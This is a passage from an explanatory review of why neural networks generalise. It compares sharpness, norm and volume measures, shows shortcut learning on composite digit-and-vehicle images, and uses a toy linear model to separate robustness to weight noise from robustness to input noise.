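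Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested scale-adjusted measures of sharpness on image and language models. These measures did not correlate well with generalisation. They were more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or harm generalisation depending on the task.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed that whether the flattest solutions generalise in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases, all of the flattest solutions generalise. In others, some don't, and methods that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In a third set of cases, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise, but these methods still find ones that do. The success of sharpness-aware minimisation is therefore not enough to show that flatness explains why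 its solutions generalise.

#### Measures that change when performance doesn't

A measure that explains generalisation should be fairly stable when test error is stable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that many measures are not. Their main example is the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. For a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on small samples of Fashion-MNIST with SGD, it was around 10⁵. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate reduced it to around 0.1. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to at least 10⁵ again, although test error changed little.

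They count several flatness measures as fragile. One reason is that normalisation layers can make a network's function independent of the overall size of its weights. Multiplying all the weights by 10 then leaves every prediction unchanged but divides every curvature by 100. Dinh and colleagues constructed their rescaling by hand, but ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. Zhang and Louis prove that two schedules for the learning rate and weight decay can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow much larger under one.

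Measures can also vary too little between datasets. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the norm of the weights gave almost the same value for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. A bound based on the probability that a random network fits the training data correctly ranked two-class versions of the three datasets by difficulty, and followed the fall in test error as the number of examples grew. This probability is the total prior volume of all the solutions that fit, so the results are good evidence that volume helps explain why some datasets are harder than others. But the bound is the same for every network that fits a given dataset, so it can't predict which of them will do best. Zhang and Louis also had to estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, which leaves out some of what finite networks learn.

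#### Sharpness over larger distances

Some of the failures come from measuring curvature too close to the solution. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined sharpness with measures of complexity, such as the norm of the weights. They took pairs of trained networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss). Guessing at random which network had the larger gap would be wrong about 50% of the time.

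For ResNet18 networks without batch normalisation, the prediction was wrong for 49.5% of pairs when Cheng and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of a scale-adjusted Hessian and complexity by the weight norm. When they instead measured sharpness by adding random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, the error fell to 3.4%. For a similar set of VGG13 networks, the error fell from 61.0% to 3.0%. The distance over which they measured sharpness usually mattered much more than whether they used the trace or the largest eigenvalue.

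The choice of complexity measure mattered more when the comparison included networks with different architectures. With noise of the same size, predictions based on the weight norm were wrong for 29.9% of pairs across four architectures. Replacing the weight norm with the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs reduced this to 2.1%. But predictions based on that noise and output size were still wrong for 31.3% of pairs of WideResNet networks without batch normalisation.

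Output size may predict test loss simply because larger outputs make each mistake add more to the loss. If a two-class network prefers the wrong class by 2, its loss on that input is about 2.1. If it prefers the wrong class by 20, the loss is about 20. Two networks can therefore make the same mistakes, while the one with larger outputs has a much larger test loss. Showing that these measures predict accuracy would require repeating the comparison with the share of wrong answers instead of the loss.

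### Simple shortcuts and shifted inputs

The tests so far used new inputs from the same source as the training data. When the source changes, simplicity bias can make a network brittle. Shah and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using images made of two parts. Images in one class had a handwritten zero from MNIST above a car from CIFAR-10, and images in the other had a handwritten one above a truck. A network could classify the images by the digit, the vehicle or both.

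Standard image classifiers reached nearly 100% test accuracy on these images. When Shah and colleagues replaced the digits with randomly chosen zeros and ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Randomising the vehicles had almost no effect. The networks had relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, even though the vehicle still indicated the correct class when the digit did not.

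Volume could favour this shortcut. Suppose the digit rule needs 100 exact bits and the vehicle rule needs 300. A random draw would then produce the digit rule 2²⁰⁰ times as often. More images of the same kind would not change this ratio, because both rules fit all of them. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, additional images contradicted the crude rule.

If the digit and vehicle disagree in a few images and the labels follow the vehicle, a network that keeps the digit rule must memorise those exceptions. Specifying which 16 of 50,000 images are exceptions takes about 200 bits, enough to cancel the digit rule's advantage in this example. A real network would probably need more bits to store the exceptions, so guess-and-check might stop favouring the shortcut with even fewer such images. Gradient descent could require many more, because the network may learn the digit rule early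 and then memorise the exceptions.

Wang and Murfet's parentheses task was similarly ambiguous, because a model could solve it by checking the nesting or by just counting. A low effective dimension doesn't remove the risk of poor performance on new inputs. In Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer, the estimated λ fell while performance on unusually large inputs got worse.

Flatness does not reliably predict performance on shifted inputs either. In several of Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparisons, sharper networks had lower error on inputs from a different source.

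### Changed weights and changed inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Resistance to such changes is partly connected to flatness. If a network's first layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W, changing the input by δ has the same effect as adding (Wδ)xᵀ/‖x‖² to W. So if the prediction for x stays correct under every small change to W, it also stays correct under every sufficiently small change to x.

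Flatness usually gives a much weaker guarantee. Random noise in a layer with 200,000 weights has on average only 1/200,000 of its squared length along any given direction, so it would rarely resemble the change an attacker chooses. Most measures of flatness also average the loss over all the training examples. If a change to the weights raises the loss on one image from 0 to 10 and doesn't change it on the other 49,999, the average rises by only 0.0002. Even perfect resistance around the training inputs would not guarantee resistance around new ones.

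Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that training on adversarial examples can flatten the loss landscape, although such training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. This doesn't show that flattening the landscape in other ways would make a network resist adversarial examples.

A linear model with two weights shows that the two kinds of robustness can be completely separate. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example the two inputs and the correct output are all the same number. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (101, −100). The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so the same change to any of these solutions raises it by the same amount. The solutions therefore have the same curvature, λ and tolerance of random weight noise.

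They respond very differently to changed inputs. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input, the typical error is 0.1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but about 14 for (101, −100). If the second input stops matching the first, and the first still gives the correct answer, (1, 0) keeps working and (0, 1) fails. Robustness to changed weights therefore does not imply robustness to changed inputs, and in this model no measurement of the training loss around a solution could reveal the difference.
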